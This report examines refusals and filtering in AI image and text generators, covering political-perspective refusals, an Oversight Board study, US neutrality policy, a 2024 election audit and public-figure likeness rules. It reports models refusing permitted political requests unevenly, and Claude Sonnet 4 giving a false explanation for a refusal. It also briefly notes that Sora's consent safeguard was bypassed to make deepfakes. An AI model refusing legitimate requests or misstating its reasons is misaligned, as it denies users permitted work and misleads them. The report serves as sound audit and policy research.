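It is unclear which part of ChatGPT refused. Its written explanation suggests that the chat model declined before DALL-E 3 received a prompt. Motoki told PsyPost that the team had at first wondered whether the system had generated disturbing images and then blocked them. If the chat model declined, there were no such images, and the refusals are evidence about GPT-4 rather than about DALL-E 3 or its filters. Sending the same requests to DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API could have helped show which part refused.

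The label "right-wing" may also have mattered more than the view itself. News reports often use the term in connection with extremism, and a language model trained on them could treat it as a warning sign. The label alone wasn't enough to cause a refusal, since ChatGPT drew 16 right-wing pictures, but it may have been enough when combined with race or gender identity. Testing several names for the same outlook would show how much the refusals depend on the wording.

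Image generators sometimes return no picture for a topic even when the prompt has no political label. Dai and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 29.9% of prompts in the religion category, and produced none in three tries for "Bangladesh's social environment toward women". But the topic alone can't fully explain ChatGPT's refusals either, because it drew the same three themes from both the left-wing and the general perspective.

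A more plausible explanation is that ChatGPT was reluctant to argue against something. Two of the refused themes have favourable names, "equality" and "acceptance", and a request for a right-wing perspective on them could easily be read as a request to criticise them. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of text models, found that refusals to argue against a position outnumbered refusals to argue for it by 2.86 to 1. The side arguing against a position in that study isn't necessarily right-wing, which suggests that the models' reluctance doesn't depend on party. Given how the themes in Motoki's study were worded, the same reluctance would mostly affect requests for right-wing perspectives.

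A rule against demeaning minorities could have a similar effect. If the model associates right-wing views on race and gender with hostility to minorities, it will refuse to draw them more often, even though the rule mentions no political side. The company might then truthfully say that it had no political aim, but conservative users still couldn't get a harmless picture of their opinions. A test of whether such a rule applies evenly would need themes on which left-wing views might offend a protected group. The quiz included religious policy, and ChatGPT drew the left-wing view of it, but one picture is not enough to show whether the rule applies evenly.

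The surveys and essays give some independent evidence that GPT-4 leans left, which makes it more plausible that a lean contributed to the refusals. But a model can prefer one side's arguments without refusing the other side's, or refuse them without having that preference.

### Later models

There appears to be no published repeat of the picture test on a model from 2025 or 2026, and no detailed exchange between the researchers and critics. Motoki told PsyPost that the findings have "limited generalizability" because the team concentrated on ChatGPT, but that the method would be easy to apply to other models. Motoki tested GPT-4V, one of the study's judges, for OpenAI in 2023 for less than $10,000, and disclosed this work in the paper.

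A newer test of prompt rewriting, by Urman and colleagues, included 20 political scenes and compared countries rather than left-wing and right-wing views. In January 2025, DALL-E 3 refused 72% of requests for political scenes in China and less than 17% of those for scenes in English-speaking countries. The requests about China were in Chinese, so language could explain part of the gap. GPT-Image-1.5, tested in April 2026, failed to return a picture for only 105 of 8,960 prompts across all subjects, but its refusals still disproportionately involved political scenes in non-Western or authoritarian places.

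Given these results, current products may not repeat the three refusals Motoki found. OpenAI has changed both its chat models and its image models since early 2024, and Google's Imagen 4 refused none of the political scenes that Urman and colleagues requested. Neither team tested a newer model by requesting the same theme from opposing political sides.

### Text models and criticism of governments

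The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a larger study of unequal political refusals, though it did not test images. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. In March 2026, it asked ten language models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places, repeating each request five times. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

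The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board counted a flattering or neutral poem as a refusal, because it failed to deliver the requested criticism. It also switched off the extra filters of the cloud services that hosted the models, so the refusals came from the models themselves. The averages conceal large differences:

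| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Another table in the Board's report, on Taiwan, gives conflicting figures for several models. Its rows seem to be mislabeled, because the rates listed for Gemini fit those given elsewhere for DeepSeek, and vice versa. The Claude figures are consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Taiwan protects free speech, so local speech laws can't fully explain the difference.

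The Board also asked the models for their opinions. Llama 4 Maverick refused requests to criticise restrictive governments far more often than requests to criticise permissive ones. Yet whenever it gave an opinion on whether users should support an authority in a restrictive country, the answer was no, nearly always on human rights grounds. Someone who saw only its refusals might wrongly infer a bias towards authoritarian governments.

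Concern about harm to users fits the pattern better than sympathy for the authorities does. Across all ten models, 57% of the answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. DeepSeek's models are an exception, since they gave favourable opinions of China's authorities in 84% and 100% of their answers and also refused criticism. The comparison supports measuring opinions and refusals separately, as Motoki and colleagues did, but not inferring one from the other.

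The Board also warns against trusting the models' explanations for their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president with the explanation that it couldn't target world leaders in any country, but it made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

The study's findings may apply to image generators because a chat model often receives the prompt first. If Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Pro handled requests in an image product, similar refusals could block a request for a protest poster before it reached the image model. But the finished product's instructions and filters could make the gap larger or smaller, so measuring it would require testing that product.

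### Demands for neutrality in the United States

Motoki and colleagues suggested two legal principles that might apply to one-sided refusals: the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the fairness doctrine, which once required broadcasters to cover public issues in a balanced way. Neither fits ChatGPT well, because the First Amendment mainly restrains the government and the Federal Communications Commission abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987. The US government has since tried two other approaches, through its own purchases and consumer protection law.

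In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Two of its three examples of the problem involve pictures and match the complaints about Gemini. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures. In the other, a model refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of others. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It also states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

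Despite those examples, the rules only partly cover image generators. The order defines its subject as models that produce "natural-language responses". The budget office's instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tell those buying image tools to use the guidance for their documentation requirements "where practicable". If an agency buys a chatbot that also generates images, the neutrality terms cover its chat model, and so probably cover that model's refusals. They are less certain to cover a separate filter that blocks finished images.

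Vought's guidance lets agencies ask vendors which types of output their filters restrict and request the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The answers would be useful evidence about unequal refusals, but agencies don't have to publish them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, describes the guidance as relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure. It could still affect products sold to everyone, since the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services.

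The second approach would reach private customers. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI. The FTC (2026) says companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes could be deceiving consumers. The test would be whether outputs serve the aims users request or reasonably expect, according to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) quotes the draft as treating truth and accuracy as an implicit aim of many requests.

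The civil liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that choosing what a model will produce is editorial judgment protected by the Constitution, and that a federal agency can't decide which outputs are accurate enough. They compare the proposal to a rule that would make newspapers change their editorial practices or carry a government disclaimer. They object that the draft singles out one side, because its examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing equity. A later commission could use the same power against a model's statements on climate or vaccines. The groups accept that the purchasing order may be lawful, since the government can choose which speech it buys. They also argue that the proposal exceeds the FTC's legal authority and is vague enough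 to let officials put improper pressure on AI companies.

The constitutional argument rests partly on the point that a generative model has no single correct output for most requests, whereas a medical classifier can be right or wrong about a diagnosis. Developers must choose which answers to prefer to make a generative model useful. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* adds that the FTC wrongly equates removing bias with introducing ideology. Gemini's diversity tuning gives each side an example. It made historical portraits less accurate, but a model that draws only non-white people receiving social services is inaccurate before anyone adjusts it.

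The FTC's announcement doesn't mention pictures or refusals, and its theory fits some cases better than others. A user who asks for the Founding Fathers reasonably expects accurate portraits, and hidden tuning that changes them resembles the conduct the FTC describes. The theory fits ChatGPT's refusal to depict a right-wing perspective on racial equality less well, because there is no accurate picture of that perspective and because ChatGPT refused openly, so nobody received a distorted image without knowing it. The FTC would have a stronger argument if a company advertised political neutrality and its model refused one side more often, or if the model gave users a false reason for refusing. Its argument would be stronger still against silent prompt rewriting, because users can't see it happen.

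## A weekly test of political images during the 2024 US election

In the last months of the 2024 US presidential campaign, OpenAI's API removed politicians' names from almost every political image request it accepted. Stability AI's API left the names in and blocked almost nothing until late October, when it began blocking most of the same requests without announcing the change. Greene and colleagues, three Princeton researchers, found this by sending the same 400 prompts to three services every week from August 4 to November 30. Earlier audits of political images had tested each service at only one point, so they could not have detected a change like Stability AI's. The results describe the services as they were in 2024, and tests before the 2026 midterms cover newer models.

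### Turning headlines into prompts

The researchers wanted requests that people might plausibly make during a campaign, so they started from news headlines. They chose 40 widely read news sites, half with good quality ratings and half with poor ones, and from May to July 2024 collected headlines from the 31 that had a working feed. In early August, after Joe Biden had left the race, they picked eight politicians: Biden, Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris, and four Democrats then in contention to be Harris's running mate (Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear).

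The test used 25 headlines for each politician. Some running-mate contenders had too few of their own, so the researchers took headlines about Harris and replaced her name with the contender's. They did this for all 25 of Walz's headlines, 22 of Beshear's and 7 of Kelly's.

GPT-4o then turned each headline into a description of a photograph, adding a setting and emotions but keeping the names. It also wrote a second version with slightly different wording. In one pair, Kelly's speech at a party dinner is "passionate" in the first version and "impassioned" in the second. The researchers sent the resulting 200 pairs of prompts in 18 weekly rounds.

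The researchers sent the prompts through APIs to OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and RealVisXL, a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL offered by the art-focused service StarryAI. They counted a block when the service returned its moderation error. This method can miss milder interventions. Lopez explains in *Understanding Content Filtering and Safeguards at Stability AI*, a help page for the company's users, that the filter sometimes blurs a flagged image instead of blocking it. If the API also did this, the researchers could have counted a blurred image as a success.

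The prompts never changed, so any change in a service's answers had to come from the service or from chance. The disadvantage is that the prompts became dated, and in late November the test was still using headlines from the spring and summer.

### Blocks and missing names

OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests, Stability AI 14.8% and StarryAI none. These rates don't count requests that passed the filters but lost the politician's name when the prompt was rewritten. Every prompt originally named a politician, but only 1% still did after OpenAI rewrote them, and most of those used "Vance" as a first name, as in "a man named Vance".

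| Service | Requests | Blocked | Accepted with a politician's name still in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,200 | 1,227 | about 60 |
| Stability AI | 7,200 | 1,063 | 6,137 |
| StarryAI | 7,200 | 0 | 7,200 |

The figure of 60 is 1% of the requests that OpenAI accepted. For the other two services, the last column is based on the assumption that they did not replace the names, since Greene and colleagues saw no evidence that they did.

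In the published examples, Walz on the campaign trail became "a Caucasian male politician" and Shapiro looking thoughtful became "a male public figure", while the rest of each scene remained. The researchers measured how much the rewriting changed using cosine similarity, a score of how close two texts are in meaning, on which identical texts get 1. The weekly average never fell below 0.92. This high score understates what the user lost, because a name is only a few words in a long description, but removing it turns a fake photograph of Shapiro into a generic picture of a politician.

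According to OpenAI (2024), in *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*, DALL-E had guardrails to decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. But in practice the API declined about one such request in six and rewrote nearly all the others to make the person anonymous. This was strict enforcement if the aim was to prevent fake photographs of candidates, and Greene and colleagues conclude that the rewriting effectively limited DALL-E 3's usefulness for political deepfakes. However, they measured the rewritten text, not the likeness in the pictures, so they can't rule out that some of the anonymous politicians resembled the real ones. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, supported the study.

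It is less clear why OpenAI blocked 17% of the prompts instead of removing the names from those too. One prompt, taken from a Newsmax headline, failed in all 18 rounds. It described Harris staging a coup against Biden, so the scene may have mattered more than the people in it. The researchers didn't sort the blocked prompts by subject, and list this as future work.

### Stability AI's four weeks of blocking

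Stability AI blocked almost nothing from August until late October. Its block rate then rose to about 64%, which Greene and colleagues call an 85-fold increase over the previous week. Those figures are consistent with 3 blocked prompts out of 400 one week and 255 the next. The higher rate lasted for four rounds and ended about two weeks after the election on November 5. Four rounds with 255 blocks and fourteen with 3 would total 1,062, one short of the published total, so no week had a block rate near the 14.8% average.

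The filter blocked 96% of the prompts about the four candidates on the presidential tickets (Trump, Vance, Harris and Walz) but only 31.5% of those about the other four politicians.

Walz's prompts and most of Beshear's were made by replacing Harris's name in headlines about her. Yet in the last week of October, Stability AI blocked prompts about Walz more often than those about any of the other seven politicians, and prompts about Beshear least often. Because the scenes came from the same pool of headlines, the name is the most likely reason for the difference. Names may also explain many of the blocked prompts about politicians who weren't on either ticket, because a prompt about one politician can mention another. In one example that Greene and colleagues print in full, Kelly is speaking against Trump. They don't report how many prompts mentioned a second politician.

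Two prompts had failed at Stability AI in every round since August, well before the jump. One showed Kelly's daughter deleting social media posts about drugs and sex, and the other showed Shapiro facing accusations of sexism and of covering up sexual harassment. A general filter for sexual content could have caught both. The late October filter seems to have been added to it for the election, since a faulty update would be unlikely to single out the candidates and then disappear two weeks after the vote.

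Stability AI never announced the change, according to Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, an article by the university's public policy school in which Shapiro, one of the researchers, explains the findings. (Jacob Shapiro is not the politician in the prompts.) The company had promised some openness. In February 2024, it signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference in which technology firms undertook to combat deceptive AI election content and to tell the public how they were doing so. Its later disclosures don't include a date for the filter:

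- On March 1, 2024, Stability AI updated its acceptable use policy to ban disinformation explicitly. That was almost eight months before the jump.
- In 2024 it told Senator Mark Warner, who had asked the signatories for details, that its Stable Assistant product stopped high-risk political prompts. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, summarised this letter in an evaluation of the accord. The Princeton study tested the API, not Stable Assistant.
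- In January 2025 it sent a statement to the institute, which appears in a collection of company replies that the Brennan Center (2025) published. The statement mentions text classifiers in the API to prevent deceptive election content, but not when they started or whether they were temporary.
- Its annual integrity report for April 2024 to April 2025, a period that includes the jump, describes prompt filters in general terms. In the published summary, Stability AI doesn't mention elections or politicians.

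The classifiers in the January statement could well be the filter that the researchers detected. The Brennan Center rated the company's commitment to public transparency "partially met".

The Brennan Center statement also makes the results from before late October harder to interpret. Stability AI wrote that it had created a way to "stylize" images when users asked for public figures such as politicians. A user who requested a photograph of Trump might have received something closer to a drawing. A test that looks only for error messages would count such partial compliance as an accepted request. The low block rate therefore doesn't prove that users could get realistic fake photographs all autumn.

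Stability AI could have announced that it was restricting pictures of candidates without publishing the filter's details, which a company might keep secret so that people who want to deceive voters can't plan around them. Without an announcement, developers who had built apps on the API would have found that most requests for candidates suddenly failed. In the Princeton SPIA article, Shapiro points out that companies have no obligation to disclose such policies, and recommends continuing public-interest audits of widely used systems. The jump in blocked prompts is a good reason to repeat these audits often. An audit in mid-October would have found that Stability AI blocked under 1% of the prompts, and the same audit soon afterwards would have found 64%.

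### Two wordings of the same request

The pairs of prompts test whether a service gives the same answer when the wording changes slightly. The paper reports three measures for each service:

| Measure | OpenAI | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive agreement | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Negative agreement | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Overall agreement | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Greene and colleagues define positive agreement as the probability that a service blocked one version of a prompt given that it blocked the other. By that definition, when OpenAI blocked one version, it blocked the other only 25% of the time. OpenAI blocked about 17% of prompts. If it also blocked the other version in 25% of those cases, it would have blocked both versions in about 4.3% of pairs and only one in 25.6%. Overall agreement would then be 74%, which is inconsistent with the published 80%.

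The numbers do fit if 0.25 is the overlap of blocks, meaning that both versions failed in a quarter of the pairs in which at least one did. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which OpenAI blocked both versions. An overall agreement of 0.80 means that it blocked exactly one version in 20% of pairs, so

$$\frac{b}{b+0.20}=0.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b\approx 0.067$$

The study had 200 pairs and 18 rounds, which makes 3,600 comparisons:

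| OpenAI's decisions on a pair | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked both versions | 6.7% | 240 |
| Blocked only one | 20.0% | 720 |
| Blocked neither | 73.3% | 2,640 |

These numbers imply 1,200 blocked requests, close to the 1,227 that the researchers counted. The conditional probability is the share of blocked requests whose partner also failed:

$$\frac{2\times 240}{2\times 240+720}=0.40$$

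When OpenAI blocked one wording, it blocked the other about 40% of the time. The two wordings got the same result 80% of the time, compared with about 72% expected by chance, which gives a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.28. These results are approximate because they are recalculated from figures rounded to two decimals. The kappa of 0.29 given earlier is slightly higher because it uses the exact overall block rate.

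The same calculation for Stability AI gives a conditional probability and a kappa of about 0.98. In a related error, the paper's text says that Stability AI made the same decision on 96% of pairs, but the table gives 99%, and 0.96 is the overlap.

The two services were inconsistent in different ways. Stability AI treated both wordings alike but changed how it handled candidates twice in about a month. OpenAI's overall refusal rate generally stayed between 15% and 20%, but its decisions on individual prompts kept changing. Of the prompts it blocked at least once, about 82% were blocked in fewer than half of the rounds, and exactly one round was the most common count.

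Some prompts were much more likely to trigger OpenAI's filters than others, although very few did so every time. If every prompt had had the same 17% chance of failing in each round, only about 0.1% would have failed nine times or more. In fact, about 18% of the prompts that ever failed did so at least nine times.

Greene and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's rewriting caused the different results for the two wordings. If the service rewrites a prompt differently each time and then filters the rewritten version, the filter can receive a harmless version one week and a more suspicious one the next. This explanation requires that at least some blocks happen after the rewriting. The researchers couldn't check, because OpenAI returned no rewritten text for blocked requests. A filter on the finished image would also give varying results, because the same prompt can produce different images.

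The design also can't separate the effect of wording from chance. The researchers sent each prompt once a week, and an identical prompt sent again that week might have received a different answer just as often as the reworded one. Their data could partly check this by showing how often OpenAI changed its decision on the same prompt from one week to the next, but the paper doesn't report that.

### Disagreement between the services

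The earlier figures for OpenAI and Stability AI (74% identical decisions and an overlap of 0.10) imply that both services blocked about 2.9% of requests. If their decisions had been unrelated, they would both have blocked about 2.5%:

$$0.170\times 0.148\approx 0.025$$

That difference is roughly 30 requests out of 7,200. Because the published figures are rounded, the kappa of about 0.03 could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.05.

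The weekly pattern helps explain why agreement between the two companies was so close to chance. In fourteen rounds, Stability AI blocked only about three prompts per round, so few blocks could overlap with OpenAI's. In the other four, it seems to have blocked candidates by name, while OpenAI mainly removed names from prompts. OpenAI blocked 14.5% of the prompts about people on the tickets and 14% of those about the others. Both figures are below its 17% average, so they probably cover a single week.

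The two companies may both have wanted to prevent deceptive pictures of candidates but used different methods, and a comparison of blocks captures only one of them. The result therefore doesn't mean that they had opposite views of what was acceptable. Even so, a user refused by one service in September had a good chance of getting a picture from the other, and StarryAI would have accepted the request in any week.

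### Politicians, parties and viewpoints

The study can show that a service blocked prompts about one politician more often than prompts about another, but not whether it treats left-wing and right-wing views alike, because a prompt that names Trump may praise or attack him. Motoki and colleagues kept the theme fixed and changed the political perspective, while the Princeton researchers based their prompts on headlines without controlling the theme. OpenAI blocked prompts about Biden at a higher rate, but the headlines about Biden also described different events.

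The three prompts that failed in every round are not good evidence of bias, even though all of them put Democrats in a bad light and came from headlines in outlets on the political right (Newsmax, the Gateway Pundit and the New York Post). Six of the eight politicians were Democrats, so three prompts drawn at random would all come from the Democrats' headlines about 42% of the time. The subjects of the prompts, which were coups, drugs and sexual harassment, could also trigger a filter whoever is in the picture.

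The researchers replaced names in 54 of the 200 headlines, but they only replaced Harris with other Democrats. Putting Trump or Vance into the same scenes would have produced matched prompts across the two parties, which could have settled the question.

During Stability AI's four weeks of blocking, its block rates were high enough to rule out a large difference between the tickets. In the last week of October, it blocked 96% of the 200 prompts about the four candidates (50 each), so only 8 got through. Even if all 8 had been about the same candidate, Stability AI would still have blocked 84% of that candidate's prompts.

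### Requests from real users

Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how people used image generators during the campaign. GPT-4o wrote their prompts as detailed descriptions of photographs, while a real user might type six words and want a cartoon. The researchers suggest asking volunteers to make election pictures with prompts they write themselves. They also left out models that people run on their own computers, because most internet users lack the skill or equipment to adapt one. They cite earlier research that found most misleading political content on social media came from ordinary users rather than organised influence campaigns.

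OpenAI has published one figure about real requests. On November 8, 2024, it estimated that ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL-E images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before Election Day, or more than 8,000 a day.

It was unusual for a company to publish even one number. In August, Senator Mark Warner's office had released the companies' letters about the accord in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), and Warner complained that they lacked specifics on enforcement. CyberScoop's *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics* reported that Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, looked for numbers in the letters that would show an effect and found none.

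The 250,000 rejections show that people wanted pictures of the candidates and that ChatGPT often refused to make them. The refusal rate is unknown because OpenAI didn't publish the total number of requests or say how many produced a recognisable politician. The number of people involved is also unclear, since a user who tries ten times adds ten rejections. Some requests may have been for deceptive images, such as fake arrests, and others for harmless ones, such as birthday cards.

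It would also be wrong to combine this figure with the study's 17% and conclude that people made about 1.5 million requests, because the 17% comes from prompts that the researchers wrote and sent through the API. ChatGPT users chose their own subjects, and ChatGPT's chat model can refuse a request before it reaches DALL-E.

OpenAI added that it had seen no evidence of influence operations using its models to win a large or lasting audience around the US election. This statement covers organised campaigns but not ordinary users, who post most misleading political content, according to research the Princeton team cites.

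## Which public figures can be pictured: company rules from 2024 to 2026

During the 2024 US election, OpenAI's image API removed politicians' names from nearly every request it accepted. In March 2025 the company began allowing pictures of adult public figures in ChatGPT, and in September it barred its new video app from depicting living people who had not agreed to appear. OpenAI gave written reasons for most of these changes. Google also loosened Gemini's limits but did not change its main written policy.

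### The near-ban

The near-ban began with a trial of DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an analysis of more than 100,000 requests from early users found about 3,500 images of public figures. The model sometimes drew celebrities whom users hadn't named, such as a real pop star in response to a vague request for a famous one. OpenAI therefore added an output filter for well-known faces, as well as refusals by ChatGPT, a longer list of blocked names and the rewriting that made people anonymous.

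OpenAI then tested the result with 500 requests for public figures written by GPT-4. None of the images showed one, so the true rate was probably below about 0.6%. A second set of 500 prompts came from trial users and was chosen because such prompts had often produced public figures:

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image system refused | 29.0% |
| A picture without a public figure | 36.5% |
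| A picture of a public figure | about 0.7% |

The safeguards worked well by OpenAI's own measure, but they blocked harmless pictures along with deceptive ones. OpenAI probably made the rule this broad because the risk from a misleading picture, according to the system card, depends greatly on how people use and distribute it, and a filter can't detect that.

A law can restrict publishing a picture rather than making it. In May 2024 OpenAI endorsed a Senate bill against distributing deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates and praised the bill's exceptions for protected speech, although OpenAI's own rule for DALL·E had no exception for satire.

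### March 2025: an opt-out instead of a ban

When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o on March 25, 2025, it stopped blocking adult public figures as a group, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). It applied to them the limits already in place for editing uploaded photographs of people, including those on erotic, hateful and violent pictures. It also tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI hoped the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political pictures.

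The company refused by default to make pictures in the style of a living artist, but it allowed pictures of a famous artist unless the artist had opted out.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the new approach in a blog post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang argued that staff at AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, because they can't foresee most of the good uses. Jang also thought that companies give too little weight to small everyday benefits, such as a good meme, compared with hypothetical worst cases. The loss from refusals goes unseen because the pictures and ideas they prevent never appear.

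Jang acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted are hard to separate when that person is a public figure. OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it let anyone its models could depict join the opt-out list. Jang expected critics to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards and replied that better technical controls had made narrower refusals possible.

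OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that competitors such as xAI restricted image generation less, which could have put pressure on OpenAI. Jang doesn't discuss competitors in the post. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't test either.

An opt-out leaves the work to the person depicted, who has to know that the list exists. Two weeks after the launch, a critical article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted that public figures were appearing in great numbers and that politicians had apparently either decided not to opt out or not heard that they could. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people opted out.

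The new rule would have failed in another way if many politicians had joined the list. The people satirists most want to draw have staff who can fill in the opt-out form, and an opt-out covers every kind of picture of a person, so a president who used it would block satire as well as fake photographs.

The list gives private people less protection. A reader asked about them under Jang's post but got no reply. Image models can draw a celebrity from a name alone because they have learned from many pictures of that person, but for a private person the user generally has to upload a photograph, which a list of names wouldn't prevent. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) barred users from editing uploaded pictures of any real individual without explicit consent. The service has no obvious way to check consent, so the rule depends largely on the user's honesty.

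Under the two rules, a satirist could ask ChatGPT for a new picture of a senator without the senator's consent, but needed that consent to edit a news photograph of the senator.

OpenAI's launch tests covered the public-figure rule together with all the company's other content rules, so they can't show how well that rule worked on its own. On prompts based on real-world use, the full system scored 99.3% for not refusing permitted requests and 93.2% for not producing forbidden content.

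### Stricter rules for video

Six months later, OpenAI released the Sora app for AI-generated video with nearly the opposite rule. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app would not make videos of public figures from text, and it would block depictions of real people in general unless they had consented. Users consented by creating a "cameo", a likeness of themselves that they could let others use and later withdraw.

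OpenAI justified the difference by citing the realism of video with sound. Unlike a still picture, a video can show a politician saying whole sentences they never said. The policy was also simpler to apply than an opt-out, since the default was to refuse. But Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, got around it and produced deepfakes on Sora within a day of Sora's release, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025).

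OpenAI's rules had a larger gap for the dead, whom the system card does not mention. MPR News (2025) reported that users made videos of Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams. Some families objected to vulgar or incriminating scenes, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). In mid-October OpenAI paused all depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control.

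Estates and authorised representatives could then ask OpenAI to keep a dead person out of Sora, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Sora could therefore depict dead people until someone opted out for them, whereas living people had to opt in. The pause on King shows a drawback of family control, because it removed the insulting videos but also stopped a teacher from making a respectful one.

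OpenAI kept the consent rule but relaxed related limits. By March 2026, users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after declaring that everyone shown had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Sora still blocked videos of public figures unless they had created their own likeness. People who had created a likeness could set extra limits on its use, such as on embarrassing scenes. OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026.

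### OpenAI's rules for its 2026 image models

OpenAI did not extend Sora's consent rule to still pictures. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no separate rule for public figures and don't mention the opt-out. OpenAI warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones, and treats such images as violations of its general usage policies.

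The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. It prohibits using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule protects celebrities and private people equally. It seems to permit an obvious cartoon of a president but not a fake photograph that viewers could mistake for real.

Other parts of the policies ban impersonation, harassment, defamation and political campaigning. They contain no exception for satire or news, although OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners. Whether a satirist can make a realistic picture therefore depends on how "confuse" is interpreted. A picture may be an obvious joke with its caption but mislead people when someone reposts it without one.

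It is also unclear how well the filters distinguish art from fakes. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user tong-118 asked the company to treat fine art of public figures differently from photorealistic images. The request suggests that the filters don't always do so, but it is only one complaint.

Users may not notice how OpenAI enforces the rule, because its newer systems often alter a request instead of refusing it. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into permitted pictures. On a test set of hostile requests, that mode produced forbidden images in 6.7% of attempts before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

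OpenAI does not publish a separate score for real people. For Images 2.5, it groups fabricated or compromising depictions of them with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and other cases. The main model returned safe images for 74.5% of the prompts in that group, blocked 23.9% and showed unsafe images for 1.64%.

### Google's and Midjourney's written rules

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also covers everyone, including the dead, but it prohibits impersonation only when users do it "in order to deceive" and don't disclose the impersonation.

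| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule on likeness | No use without consent that could confuse authenticity | No undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive |
| Politics | No campaigning, lobbying or election interference | No misleading claims about government or democratic processes, if meant to deceive |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or where public benefits substantially outweigh harms |
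| What a depicted person can do | Public figures could opt out by form (2025 rule) | Complain after someone has made the picture |

OpenAI's and Google's rules can differ on a joke that fools people. If a user makes a realistic picture of a mayor to amuse friends, and strangers later believe it is real, the user may have broken OpenAI's rule but probably not Google's, since the user did not intend to deceive anyone. Google's rule protects satire and news better as written, but it is harder to enforce with a filter, which has to infer the user's intention from a prompt.

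Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list the kinds of output that Gemini should avoid, such as gore and harassment, but have no separate category for real people or public figures. Google acknowledges that Gemini may sometimes break the guidelines.

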